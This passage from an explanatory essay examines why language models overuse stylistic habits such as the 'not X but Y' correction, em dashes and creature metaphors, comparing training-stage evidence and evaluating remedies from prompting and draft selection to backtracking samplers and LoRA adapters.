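A defender of the generation explanation could reasonably reply that every model faces the same difficulty after "This is", but that models differ in how probable they find each continuation. Training sets those probabilities, however. Decoding can increase a lead that "not just" already has, but it can't create one, and the first use of the phrase may make later uses more likely. At a temperature of 1 with no tokens discarded, decoding leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Its effect in commercial chatbots depends partly on the settings that companies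 choose, and on how often a rhetorical pattern is the most probable option when several continuations are plausible.

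## Evidence that separates the explanations

If a pattern comes from the training text, it should already be frequent in the base model. If it comes from rewards, it should be about as common in the base model as in the training text, and become more common during preference training. If it comes from word-by-word generation, every version of the model should overuse it, and the excess should shrink as the temperature rises toward 1.

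If a pattern becomes more common during supervised fine-tuning, more than one explanation fits. The example answers may be full of the pattern, but earlier models often wrote those answers and may have learned the pattern from a reward. The rise may also come from the change of genre, from continuing a text to answering a question.

### Base models and their post-trained versions

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 human texts, ranging from podcast transcripts to academic articles. They gave six models the first passage, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the results with the author's own second passage. The models were two base versions of Meta's Llama 3, the post-trained versions of the same two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. Because every model had a long sample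 of the real text to imitate, uncertainty about the genre should have mattered less than it does with a short request.

The base models used grammatical features at rates similar to people's, while the post-trained models differed much more. Besides its many participial clauses, GPT-4o used clauses such as "that he resigned" as the subject of a sentence 2.6 times as often as people did. Its vocabulary was even less typical. It used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "tapestry" 155 times as often, and "tapestry" appeared in 23 percent of its texts. The larger post-trained Llama used "unease" 63 times as often as people did. The base models also overused words, but in some cases this was due to a single document. The smaller one used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because one text repeated the name 308 times.

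If the training text alone had caused these habits, the base Llama models should have shown them. They mostly did not, so Reinhart and colleagues attribute the habits to post-training. However, all the Llama models, including the base versions, joined clauses with words like "and" more often than people did and used fewer softening words such as "barely" and "nearly". The study also did not count the corrective construction or the em dash. Meta has not documented its post-training well enough for outsiders to separate the effect of example answers from that of preferences.

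*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* found a similar result when comparing writing styles. Of the models tested in English, a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest overall to human writing, and OpenAI's old base model davinci-002 also did very well. One result fits the generation explanation better. When GPT-3.5-turbo continued texts directly, without a chat format, its style was very close to human writing at a temperature of 1 but ranked second to last at 0. Decoding can evidently distort a model's style, although the study found no systematic effect of temperature across models.

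Comparing old base models with new chatbots is less informative than comparing two versions of one model. Davinci-002 was also the last model in that study trained without text from earlier language models, so its natural style may come partly from its pretraining text. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* has the same problem. It found that newer post-trained models wrote news with less varied grammar and vocabulary than older models not trained to follow instructions.

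Freeburg compared em dash use in the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the same ten essay topics. The base model produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000, and the post-trained model produced none in 9,241. Four dashes are too few for a precise rate, but the result is close to Pew's figure of 0.58 for web pages at the start of 2023. The post-trained model wrote no em dashes in Freeburg's other tests either, so Meta's post-training probably removed them.

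Freeburg takes the base model's few em dashes as a sign of a latent tendency that other companies' training amplifies. But any model that had learned ordinary English would be expected to use a few. Testing for amplification would require the base version of a model that uses many em dashes after further training, and Freeburg didn't have one.

### Changes from stage to stage

Comparing checkpoints can show more precisely when a pattern spreads. Peng and colleagues gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to twelve checkpoints from five open model families and counted the Mandarin construction "not X, but Y". The table shows the change in uses per 10,000 characters at each step, on prompts that both checkpoints answered.

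| Model family | Base to fine-tuned | Fine-tuned to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | +0.015 | no checkpoint |
| Llama 3.1 / Tülu 3 | +0.019 | +0.154 |
| OLMo 2 | +0.077 | +0.124 |
| MiMo | +0.131 | no checkpoint |
| InternLM2 | +0.165 | no checkpoint |

Post-training made the construction more common in these models, but all seven increases are small. The two steps together added about 0.17 uses per 10,000 characters for Tülu 3 and 0.20 for OLMo 2, while the five commercial models used it 1.10 to 3.13 times on the same measure. In the comparison with people, which counts only Chinese characters, ten of the twelve open checkpoints were below 0.5, compared with an average of 0.942 for people.

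If rises and falls were equally likely, seven rises in a row would happen less than 1 percent of the time. But a rate near zero has little room to fall, and at least one checkpoint never used the construction in the tasks shared with the human comparison. Two of the increases are also fragile. OLMo 2's first increase becomes a decrease without the answers that were cut off, and a substantial part of MiMo's rate comes from concentrated repetition of the construction.

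Zamaraeva and colleagues tracked the use of "rather than" across the later training stages of Tülu 3 by having each checkpoint write research papers from 100 titles and abstracts. The rates below are per 1,000 words and exclude a few topics for which a model's paper was unusable. The last column includes those topics.

| Tülu 3 checkpoint | 2019 topics | 2026 topics | Uses in all first drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
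| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.04 | 0.44 | 23 |
| After DPO | 0.09 | 0.22 | 21 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.04 | 0.21 | 26 |

There is no sign of an increase. The phrase appeared so rarely that the test could easily have missed a 50% rise, but it would have detected a rise close in size to the gap between Tülu 3 and the newer GPT models, which used the phrase more than 1.6 times per 1,000 words. The researchers did not test the base model, so they don't know whether fine-tuning had already changed the rate.

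The two studies found different effects of DPO. One found that it produced Tülu 3's largest increase in the Mandarin construction, while the other found no increase in "rather than". Both results may be right, since the studies counted different constructions in different languages and kinds of writing. DPO could make a model more emphatic in commentary or speeches without affecting its research papers.

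The preference data do not explain the difference, however. The AI judge whose choices trained Tülu 3 slightly favored "rather than" and disfavored the English "not X but Y". If those preferences had carried over into Mandarin, we would expect the opposite result. The Mandarin construction appears in only 161 answers across about 272,000 pairs, so the model is very unlikely to have learned it from those examples alone. It may have spread as a by-product of a broader change in style.

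Decoding could also have exaggerated the increase. Peng and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 for 725 of the prompts, and at that setting the program raises each probability to the tenth power before rescaling. Suppose that a model must choose between a correction and a direct statement, and that DPO raises the probability of the correction from 45 to 55 percent. Its share of the output then jumps from

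0.45¹⁰ / (0.45¹⁰ + 0.55¹⁰) ≈ 12%

to about 88 percent. A rise from 10 to 30 percent would be almost invisible, because the direct statement would still win nearly every time. The other prompts used a temperature of 0.7, but the researchers chose the setting to suit the task, so comparing the two groups wouldn't reveal the effect of temperature.

Neither study can isolate a cause, because each stage of training changes both the texts and the training method, and may also make answers longer. In the Mandarin study, the prompt format also changed, from a plain question-and-answer frame for base models to each later checkpoint's own chat format.

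The name of a stage is also a poor guide to its effects. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied OLMo 3, an open model family with several lines of post-training that start from the same base model. They had each checkpoint answer the same prompts 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much of the base model's variety each stage removed or restored, in percentage points.

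| Line of training | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct lines are trained in the same three stages but on different data. Think's example answers came from two reasoning models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. DPO removed far more variety from Instruct than from Think, probably because Think had little left by that stage. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model. Still, anyone who had studied only one line would have badly misjudged how much variety DPO removes in the other.

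All of these checkpoints used the same decoding settings, so training must account for the differences between them. The Think models did not regain the lost variety when they answered without reasoning in writing. However, the models' wording stayed as varied or became more varied while the meanings converged, so the loss of variety that Karouzos and colleagues measured is a different problem from the repetition of rhetorical patterns.

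Researchers could use the same checkpoints to count those patterns. RL-Zero would test Salvaggio's idea that rewards for correct answers cause the corrective construction, because it applies reinforcement learning to the base model without first training it on example answers or preference pairs. The Instruct line would show whether habits pass from one model to another, because some of its example answers came from GPT-4.1, which used more em dashes than any other model in Freeburg's tests. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses another suitable family, Apertus 1.5, whose developers applied reinforcement learning before DPO. Comparing it with OLMo could help show whether an effect comes from a training stage itself or from the order of the stages.

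### How OpenAI traced the goblins

Only a model's developer can examine the rewards used to train it. In April 2026, OpenAI published an investigation into why its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began investigating its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included in the investigation. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI did not find these increases especially alarming.

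The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* mentions users who complained of seeing "goblin" in "almost every conversation". This time OpenAI found that the habit was concentrated among people who had chosen a personality called Nerdy, one of several styles that ChatGPT offered. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of all responses and 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions. Relative to the number of responses, it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT:

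(66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI points out that a trend picked up from the internet should have been spread more evenly. Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language, which was part of the explanation. But mentions of goblins had also increased from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them.

OpenAI's staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2 percent of the datasets. OpenAI did not publish how much higher the scores were. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so the reward could have been favoring playfulness in general, though it would still have made goblins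 more common.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but OpenAI found that mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. The model uses the same weights for every personality, and reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a change made for one prompt will affect only that prompt.

The habit then passed into fine-tuning because OpenAI used some of the answers from reinforcement learning as example answers. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Outsiders examining GPT-5.5's checkpoints might have seen the creatures appear during fine-tuning and blamed the example answers, but the habit came from a reward used in training an earlier model.

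One of OpenAI's remedies was to retire the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking then dropped. The drop is weak evidence about whether the model itself had changed, because Nerdy had produced two thirds of ChatGPT's goblin mentions, and retiring it would have removed most of those even if the model had stayed the same.

The company also removed the reward from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had already begun. The Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5, but the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. The investigation gives no results for a model trained entirely after the changes.

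OpenAI resorted to a prompt instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Gizmodo reported that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. OpenAI did not report how well it worked, but published a command that removes it for anyone who wants the creatures back, which suggests that the model would still produce them without it.

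### From goblins to corrections

There is strong evidence that a reward drove the increase in creature words. The reward favored them directly, and they became more common as training with it went on. OpenAI did not publish a matching training run without the reward, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the increase came from the reward and how much from the reused answers.

The Nerdy reward affected responses to users who had never selected Nerdy, so a preference in one kind of writing could plausibly spread to others. This answers one objection to the reward explanation for corrections, that raters' taste for corrections in, say, persuasive essays is unlikely to affect how a model writes research papers.

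The goblin case doesn't show that rewards also caused the habit of making corrections. OpenAI could trace the goblins to one reward because they were concentrated in one personality. But "rather than" is frequent in both GPT and Claude models, and commercial models from five companies overuse the Mandarin construction. If rewards are responsible, several companies must have rewards that favor corrections, or some must have trained on text from models that already had the habit.

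Corrections are also harder to judge than goblins. A goblin is plainly out of place in an answer about taxes, but nearly half of the models' Mandarin corrections were needed. A reward for clear explanations would rightly favor some corrections, and an investigator would have to separate those from the rest.

### An experiment that could decide

To test the reward explanation, Peng and colleagues would retrain copies of one fine-tuned model on two versions of the same preference data. Some copies would learn from the original data, and others from a version changed only by an editor rewriting each correction as a direct statement. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much the rate of corrections varies by chance.

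A third group of copies would control for the effects of editing, which can make a text less natural. These copies would learn from pairs with equally large edits to sentences that contain no correction. If the rate fell only when corrections were removed, editing itself could not be the reason. Researchers could also add corrections to the rejected answers. If the reward explanation is right, this should push the rate below that of the starting model.

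Tülu 3's data would be a poor choice for a Mandarin version of this experiment, because editing every answer that contains the construction would change less than 0.1 percent of the pairs. An English version would have more answers to edit, or researchers could write additional pairs. If the unedited group used "rather than" 0.3 times per 1,000 words and the edited group 0.2, each group would have to write about 400,000 words for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly three times as much as each Tülu 3 checkpoint wrote for Zamaraeva and colleagues, and the groups would need to write even more if the uses clustered in a few papers.

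Peng and colleagues would measure how many answers contain a correction, how often each answer repeats it, and whether the context calls for it. These measurements could distinguish a model that makes more corrections from one that repeats the same few, and would show whether training adds needed corrections or mainly unneeded ones.

Varying β, the strength of the drift penalty, also tests the reward explanation. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of a construction by exp(reward gap/β), so halving β should square that factor. If the odds tripled at one value of β, they should increase ninefold at half that value. Training may stop short of the optimum, but if the construction's rate hardly changed with β, that would count against the reward explanation.

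The experiment could cover fine-tuning too. Researchers would prepare two sets of example answers, with and without corrections, and combine each with the original and edited preference pairs. Suppose that a model without either source of corrections uses the construction twice per 10,000 words, that the example answers double the rate, and that the rewards triple it. The four combinations would then give

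2, 4, 6 and 12 uses per 10,000 words

If the example answers caused the whole excess, editing the preference pairs would make no difference. Researchers could measure how much decoding adds by generating text from every copy at a temperature of 1 with no tokens discarded, and again at lower temperatures.

Testing the training-text explanation the same way would require pretraining several base models, which is far more expensive. It would be cheaper to start by counting corrections in an open model's pretraining text and in what its base version writes in the same genres. OLMo's developers have published both the text and the model. If the base model used corrections at the same rate as its pretraining text, and people writing in those genres used them much less, the selection of training text would explain that part of the excess.

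An open model might still fail to develop the habit, since Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 show so little of it. That negative result would not show what happens in commercial models. The companies that make those models could start investigating without retraining anything. OpenAI's comparison of answers with and without "goblin" would work just as well for "rather than", but no company seems to have published such a comparison.

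## Reducing the patterns without retraining

Most people who want fewer corrections and em dashes can't change a model's weights. They can still give the model instructions, choose among several drafts, ask for a rewrite, or run a filter while the model writes.

### Asking the model to stop

The easiest remedy is to add a line to the prompt. Boggia had three sizes of Claude write 72 Italian texts. Half used a neutral prompt, and half used the same prompt with an added one-line instruction to write affirmatively and avoid forms such as "Non è X. È Y" ("It isn't X. It's Y") and "non X ma Y" ("not X but Y"). The table shows corrections per 10,000 words, with each rate based on 12 texts.

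| Genre | Neutral prompt | With the instruction | Reduction | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 | 72% | 0.03 |
| Argumentative essays | 56.9 | 17.2 | 70% | 0.004 |
| Promotional text | 32.3 | 16.8 | 48% | 0.43 |

The evidence is strongest for the drop in essays, which would remain statistically significant under a strict correction for testing three genres (p below about 0.017, or 0.05/3). The drop in speeches would not, and the drop in promotional text could easily be chance.

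The larger models obeyed much better than the smallest. Under the instruction, Sonnet and Opus stopped using the construction altogether, while Haiku used it about half as often as before. Boggia observes that the instruction brought the models back to roughly the human rate, which is about 14 per 10,000 words in Italian speeches and 12 in essays. But this is true only of the average. If the three models wrote similar amounts, Haiku must have produced all the remaining corrections, at a rate in speeches of

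3 × 10.9 ≈ 33 per 10,000 words

and about 52 in essays. Sonnet and Opus ended up below the human rate and Haiku far above it. The human rates are also shaky, since the one for essays comes from a single author, the eighteenth-century jurist Cesare Beccaria.

People had less success getting rid of em dashes. Goedecke calls it "surprisingly hard" to prompt models to avoid them, and links to a thread on OpenAI's forum where users describe their failed attempts. According to the heise online article *Sam Altman*, OpenAI knew about the problem but had been unable to solve it.

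In November 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do" when a user's custom instructions forbid em dashes, as Storyboard18's *Sam Altman celebrates 'no em-dash' update, sparks online debate among ChatGPT Users* (2025) reported. Custom instructions are standing requests that ChatGPT applies to all of a user's conversations. OpenAI said more modestly, in a statement quoted by heise online, that ChatGPT was now "better at" avoiding em dashes if the custom instructions explicitly asked it to.

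The earlier complaints on the forum are compatible with a reduction as large as the one Boggia measured. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words in Freeburg's tests. If an instruction cut that by 72 percent, about 3 per 1,000 words would remain, or 1.5 in a 500-word answer. If the dashes fell at random, the chance of finding at least one in such an answer would be

1 − e^(−1.5) ≈ 78%

A researcher would call this a large effect, but a user who wrote "never use em dashes" would still find them in most answers.

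Altman's announcement came within days of a new model's release, which may explain why the instruction began to work. OpenAI's release notice, *GPT‑5.1* (November 12, 2025), describes GPT-5.1 Instant as better at following instructions. If the new model made the difference, users could control the habit with a prompt only because OpenAI had first changed the weights.

### What an instruction leaves in place

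An instruction to avoid a phrase such as "not just" can make it much less probable while the instruction remains in the context. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so a conversation without it starts with the old probabilities.

The instruction's effect could also weaken as a conversation grows. More of the context is then the model's own writing, including any corrections it wrote despite the instruction, and the model continues from that text. Boggia tested single texts, so the results don't show how well the added line would work over a long conversation.

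In Boggia's own test, two of the three models completely dropped a habit when asked. Boggia still considers prompting the least robust remedy, because post-trained models differ more from human writers than base models do. That difference is evidence about where the habits come from, but it is little evidence about whether a model will drop one when asked.

AI companies use instructions in the same way. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. In those it released in July 2024, it told Claude to avoid openers such as "Certainly!" and "Of course!", according to Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes*. In 2025, it added a rule to the Claude Sonnet 4 prompt against starting an answer by calling the question good, great or fascinating.

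Breunig (2025), in *Comparing system prompts across Claude versions*, describes system prompt rules against unwanted behaviors as hot-fixes, temporary patches that Anthropic removes once it has trained the behavior out of the next model. Claude 3.7's prompt, for example, had a rule against "hackneyed imagery" in poems. Claude 4's prompt left out all of the 3.7 prompt's hot-fixes, and Breunig thinks reinforcement learning had almost certainly made them unnecessary.

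But habits can outlast a prompt fix or appear in another model. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 banned the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, reports that Anthropic removed the ban in April, presumably because Opus 4.7 no longer needed it. By September, the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 banned the same three words. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, quotes the prompt's explanation that such words "come off as disingenuous". Breunig (2026), in *What we can learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 system prompt*, calls model quirks a moving target for prompt writers.

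These prompts show which habits Anthropic wanted to suppress, but neither Breunig nor Willison measured how often Claude used the banned words with and without the rule. The published prompts are also incomplete. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a feature missing from its published prompt, its answer described further instructions that Anthropic adds depending on which tools are active.

An instruction might even backfire, because banning a phrase puts that phrase into the context. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) mentions this risk, citing earlier research on the "pink elephant problem", named after the difficulty of not thinking of a pink elephant when told not to. Text in a system prompt can reappear in answers. Fable 5.1's prompt includes a sample reply that offers a child a birthday banner with a skateboarding axolotl, and when Willison sent Claude the request from that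 example, the reply repeated the sample almost word for word. But Claude was meant to follow that sample, and a prohibition may work differently. Boggia's instruction spelled out the forms to avoid, and the rate still fell in all three genres.

### Choosing a draft or rewriting it

Boggia also tested two methods that require more computing but no access to the weights. One generates six drafts and keeps the one with the fewest corrections per 10,000 words. The other asks for a rewrite of a draft that turns the corrections into direct statements. The table shows the resulting rates.

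| Genre | Single draft | Best of six | Rewritten draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 22.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Promotional text | 82.1 | 33.6 | 0.0 |
| Argumentative essays | 75.0 | 29.1 | 0.0 |

Boggia used only two prompts per genre and ran no significance tests. The starting rate for promotional text was 82.1 in this test and 32.3 in the test of the instruction, which shows how much these figures depend on the prompts and on chance.

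Choosing among drafts works best when drafts without a correction are reasonably common. If half the drafts contain a correction, all six will contain one only 1.6 percent of the time (0.5^6), but if 90 percent do, that rises to 53 percent (0.9^6). This may be why the method removed every correction from the speeches, which started with the lowest rate, but left many in the other genres. It would also help less with long texts, since almost every long draft will contain a correction.

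The method requires generating six times as much text as a single draft, but it changes the model's writing very little. It can make a given draft at most six times as likely as before, and it never makes the model write a sentence it would not have written anyway. Boggia considers it the gentlest of the methods.

Rewriting the text in one more pass removed every correction that Boggia's program could detect. But when Zamaraeva and colleagues had models revise research papers without instructions about style, most of the models ended up using more corrections. A second pass seems to help only if the model is told what to remove.

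A different model can also do the second pass. Oremus quotes advice from a Reddit forum to paste Claude's output into another chatbot and tell it to act as a copy editor that strictly bans "negative pairings". But the other chatbot will have its own habits, and any rewrite can change the meaning. Boggia reports only the rate of corrections, so the test doesn't show how well the content was preserved.

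Removing every correction would also leave fewer than human writers use, and some corrections are useful. In the Mandarin study by Peng and colleagues, nearly half of the models' corrections were needed. A human editor can judge whether each one is needed. Zamaraeva and colleagues drafted parts of their paper with Claude and then, among other edits, removed ten uses of "rather than" by hand.

Such editing usually takes more than deleting a clause. Zamaraeva and colleagues compared the first and latest versions of about 800 papers from 2026 and found 576 passages whose authors had removed "rather than". In 490 of these, the words just before the phrase were also changed or cut as part of a larger rewrite.

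### Going back when a banned phrase appears

A filter can also act while the model is writing. The crudest kind bans certain tokens outright, which blocks a lot of text it wasn't meant to block. Paech and colleagues give the example of "catatonic", which a model may split into the tokens "cat" and "atonic". Banning "cat" would block every other word that starts with that token. To prevent "not just bread" this way, a filter would have to ban "not".

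The Antislop sampler, which Paech and colleagues developed, waits until a whole banned phrase has appeared and then goes back. It stores the probabilities the model computed at each position and checks the text against a list of banned patterns. When it finds one, it deletes the text back to where the pattern began and lowers the probability of the token that started it:

new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

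The setting s runs from 0, which allows the pattern freely, to 1, which effectively forbids it. The program then draws again from the adjusted probabilities, using only tokens whose probability is at least a certain fraction of the most likely token's.

Suppose that the banned pattern begins with "not just" and ends with "It's", and that the model has written "This is not just bread. It's". The sampler goes back to the position after "This is". If "not" had a probability of 30 percent there and s is 0.2, its probability falls to

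0.30 × 10^(−2) = 0.3%

If "a" is now the most likely token at 50 percent and the cutoff is a tenth of the top token's probability, only tokens with at least 5 percent remain. This removes "not", and the sentence will probably continue "This is a". The penalty applies only at this position, so the model can still use "not" elsewhere, but it also rules out harmless continuations such as "This is not cheap".

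A banned word can still appear when there is no good alternative. In an example from Paech and colleagues, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving while "tapestry" is on the list. The model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 99 percent and the runner-up, "Mural", 0.05 percent. With s at 0.2, "Tapestry" drops to 0.99 percent, still about 20 times as likely as "Mural". "Mural" falls below the cutoff, so the sampler picks "Tapestry" again and then ignores that occurrence to avoid an endless loop.

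Paech and colleagues tested the sampler on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, with 1,000 creative writing prompts and lists of 2,000 to 8,000 patterns. At full strength it removed every banned pattern, and GPT-5 scored the writing slightly higher than the unfiltered model's. Token banning with the longest list lowered the score from about 68 out of 100 to 28, as the text became repetitive and incoherent. In a separate test on Qwen3 4B, a small open model, the sampler used search patterns that match any wording of "not X, but Y" and reduced the rate of the construction to zero.

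With s at 0.4, the sampler removed about 90 percent of banned phrases from ordinary stories but still allowed a phrase when the prompt explicitly asked for it. This is useful for words like "tapestry", but it might not spare the corrections a reader needs, because the sampler relies on how probable the opening token is compared with its alternatives. The language models that Peng and colleagues used as judges favored needed and unneeded corrections about equally. If a model's own probabilities don't separate the two any better, a weaker ban will let through some of each.

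The main drawback is speed, since the model has to generate text again each time the sampler goes back. Banning 1,000 patterns cut output per second by 69 percent, so the same text would take about 3 times as long. Banning 8,000 cut it by 96 percent, so the text would take about 25 times as long. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures, because few people would need such long lists and because the version they timed generates text in chunks and checks each chunk only once it is complete. Banning a single construction should cause much less backtracking, although a correction can run across two sentences, so removing one means discarding more text than removing a single banned word.

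The sampler also needs the probabilities of the tokens the model didn't choose, which are available to people who run an open model but not to ordinary users of a chatbot app. Paech and colleagues also use the sampler to produce training data, so a model can learn to avoid the patterns without the slowdown.

Boggia suggests other ways to steer a model without changing its weights, but has not tested them on corrections. A small classifier could predict whether a sentence is heading toward "Not X. Y" and lower the probability of continuations that lead there. Another method would compare the model's internal activity on emphatic and plain versions of the same sentences, then subtract the difference as the model writes. This may also remove something worth keeping, such as the ability to make a justified correction.

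### Whether another form takes its place

A model can avoid a banned phrasing and still make the same rhetorical move in other words. Boggia's program counts forms of "not X but Y" and would miss an Italian equivalent of "rather than" or "X, not Y", so the counts of zero for Sonnet and Opus don't prove that they stopped making this kind of correction. Choosing the best of six drafts has the same weakness, because a draft full of uncounted forms would still score as clean.

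Some substitution could follow from the arithmetic of a ban alone. Suppose that after "This is" a model gives "not" a probability of 30 percent, "a" 50 percent and "more" 20 percent, and that "more" usually leads to "more than bread. It's a love letter". If a filter removes "not", the others share its probability in proportion:

"a": 0.50/0.70 ≈ 71%

"more": 0.20/0.70 ≈ 29%

The "more than" version becomes over 40 percent more frequent, although nothing has increased the model's underlying tendency to produce it. The direct openings also become more frequent, and some of the sentences they begin will end in "a love letter, not a product".

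Zamaraeva and colleagues expect substitution for a different reason. They suspect that models make corrections in order to seem careful, so that suppressing one phrase would simply move that function to another. As evidence they cite GPT-6-sol's revisions. On 2026 topics, as on 2019 topics, "rather than" became rarer and "X, not Y" more common, and their combined rate per 1,000 words rose slightly:

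2.24 + 1.42 = 3.66 before revision

1.89 + 1.94 = 3.83 after revision

These totals can't show whether the model replaced one phrase with the other or cut some sentences and added different ones. For the Claude models, Zamaraeva and colleagues matched each draft sentence containing "rather than" with the closest sentence in the revision.

| Model | Sentences that lost "rather than" | Another contrast took its place |
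|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92 | 21 |

Overall, another contrast replaced the phrase in 29 of 158 sentences, or 18 percent. Sonnet and Opus used "X, not Y" more often in their revisions, but mostly in new sentences. Direct replacement was therefore uncommon in these models, though a paper can still end up with as many corrections as before if the new sentences contain them. The matching did not cover GPT-6-sol, whose totals look most like direct replacement.

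None of the prompts for these revisions told the models to avoid a phrase. A model told to avoid "rather than" might substitute an equivalent more often. Paech and colleagues cite machine translation research in which models got around banned words by changing the spelling slightly or using closely related forms.

Researchers could measure substitution by repeating Boggia's test and counting every form of correction, including those the instruction doesn't mention. If the banned forms fell by 30 uses per 10,000 words and the others rose by 20, the net reduction would be 10, only a third of what it seemed. Readers would also have to judge the results, since a model might replace a form that few people notice with one that annoys them more.

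## Reducing the patterns by retraining

A developer who can change a model's weights can weaken a habit for all users at once, without a reminder in every prompt or a filter that slows the model down. What the developer has to change depends on the habit's cause. If the cause is the pretraining text, the developer would have to change that text and pretrain again, the most expensive remedy. If it is the example answers, replacing them and fine-tuning again would be enough. If it is the rewards, the developer has to change what raters and reward models favor. If the cause is that the model generates text word by word, there is nothing comparable to replace, though training could still make openings such as "not just" less probable.

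A habit that comes from two sources has to be fixed at both. In the earlier case, where the example answers double the rate of corrections and the rewards triple it, cleaning up only the example answers would lower the rate from 12 to 6 per 10,000 words, still three times the rate without either source.

Fine-tuning can also suppress a habit that came from somewhere else, so its success doesn't reveal the cause. The cause still matters to a developer, because if it stays in place, it will affect the next model too. Researchers can occasionally find the texts responsible. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's overuse of the name Elias and of lighthouses to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A developer could delete those stories, much as OpenAI filtered out examples with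 creature words.

Deleting every example that contains a correction would remove a lot of good writing. Boggia suggests rewriting the sentences but keeping their content, so that "I am not a consultant. I am an architect of change" becomes "I work as a consultant, with a focus on organisational change". These pairs can be used as example answers or as preference data.

### An adapter trained on plain answers

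Boggia used pairs of this kind to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on a single graphics card. The method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the model's own weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Where the model has a large matrix of weights W, the adapter adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

new W = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so together they hold about 262,000. Training changes only the numbers in A and B, and anyone running the model can detach the adapter afterwards.

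The first adapter learned from 570 pairs by DPO, with the plain version as the preferred answer. It ranked the training pairs well, but on new Italian prompts the rate of corrections rose from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. DPO's objective allows this to happen. For each pair, training tries to increase

ln(new / old probability of the plain answer) − ln(new / old probability of the emphatic answer)

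Suppose the plain answer becomes ten times less probable and the emphatic one a hundred times less. The difference between their changes in log probability rises from zero to ln 0.1 − ln 0.01 ≈ 2.3, which counts as progress. But both answers are now less probable, and the lost probability has gone to other texts, which may contain just as many corrections. Boggia did not check whether this caused the reported rise, and ran no significance test, so the rise could also be due to chance.

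Supervised fine-tuning trained the second adapter on 797 plain answers, without the emphatic versions. The rate fell from 75.4 to 1.7 per 10,000 words, or by 98 percent. Fine-tuning clearly worked better here, but the second attempt also used more data and an adapter of rank 32, twice the rank of the first.

An adapter also has a strength setting, the scaling coefficient α:

new W = W + αBA

At 0 the adapter is off, and at 1 it has its full effect. Boggia tried five settings and counted corrections per 10,000 words.

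| α | Speeches | Argumentative essays | Promotional text | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5 | 51.3 | 68.5 | 61.4 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 38.2 | 96.0 | 55.9 |
| 0.50 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 32.7 | 23.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.0 | 12.3 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 4.7 |

At a setting of 0.75, the essays contain about 12 corrections per 10,000 words, almost exactly the Italian human rate. But the speeches contain none at that setting, while human speakers make about 14 per 10,000 words. Boggia estimates that speeches would need a setting near 0.4. A single setting therefore can't suit every genre, and a chatbot would have to recognize the genre before choosing a setting.

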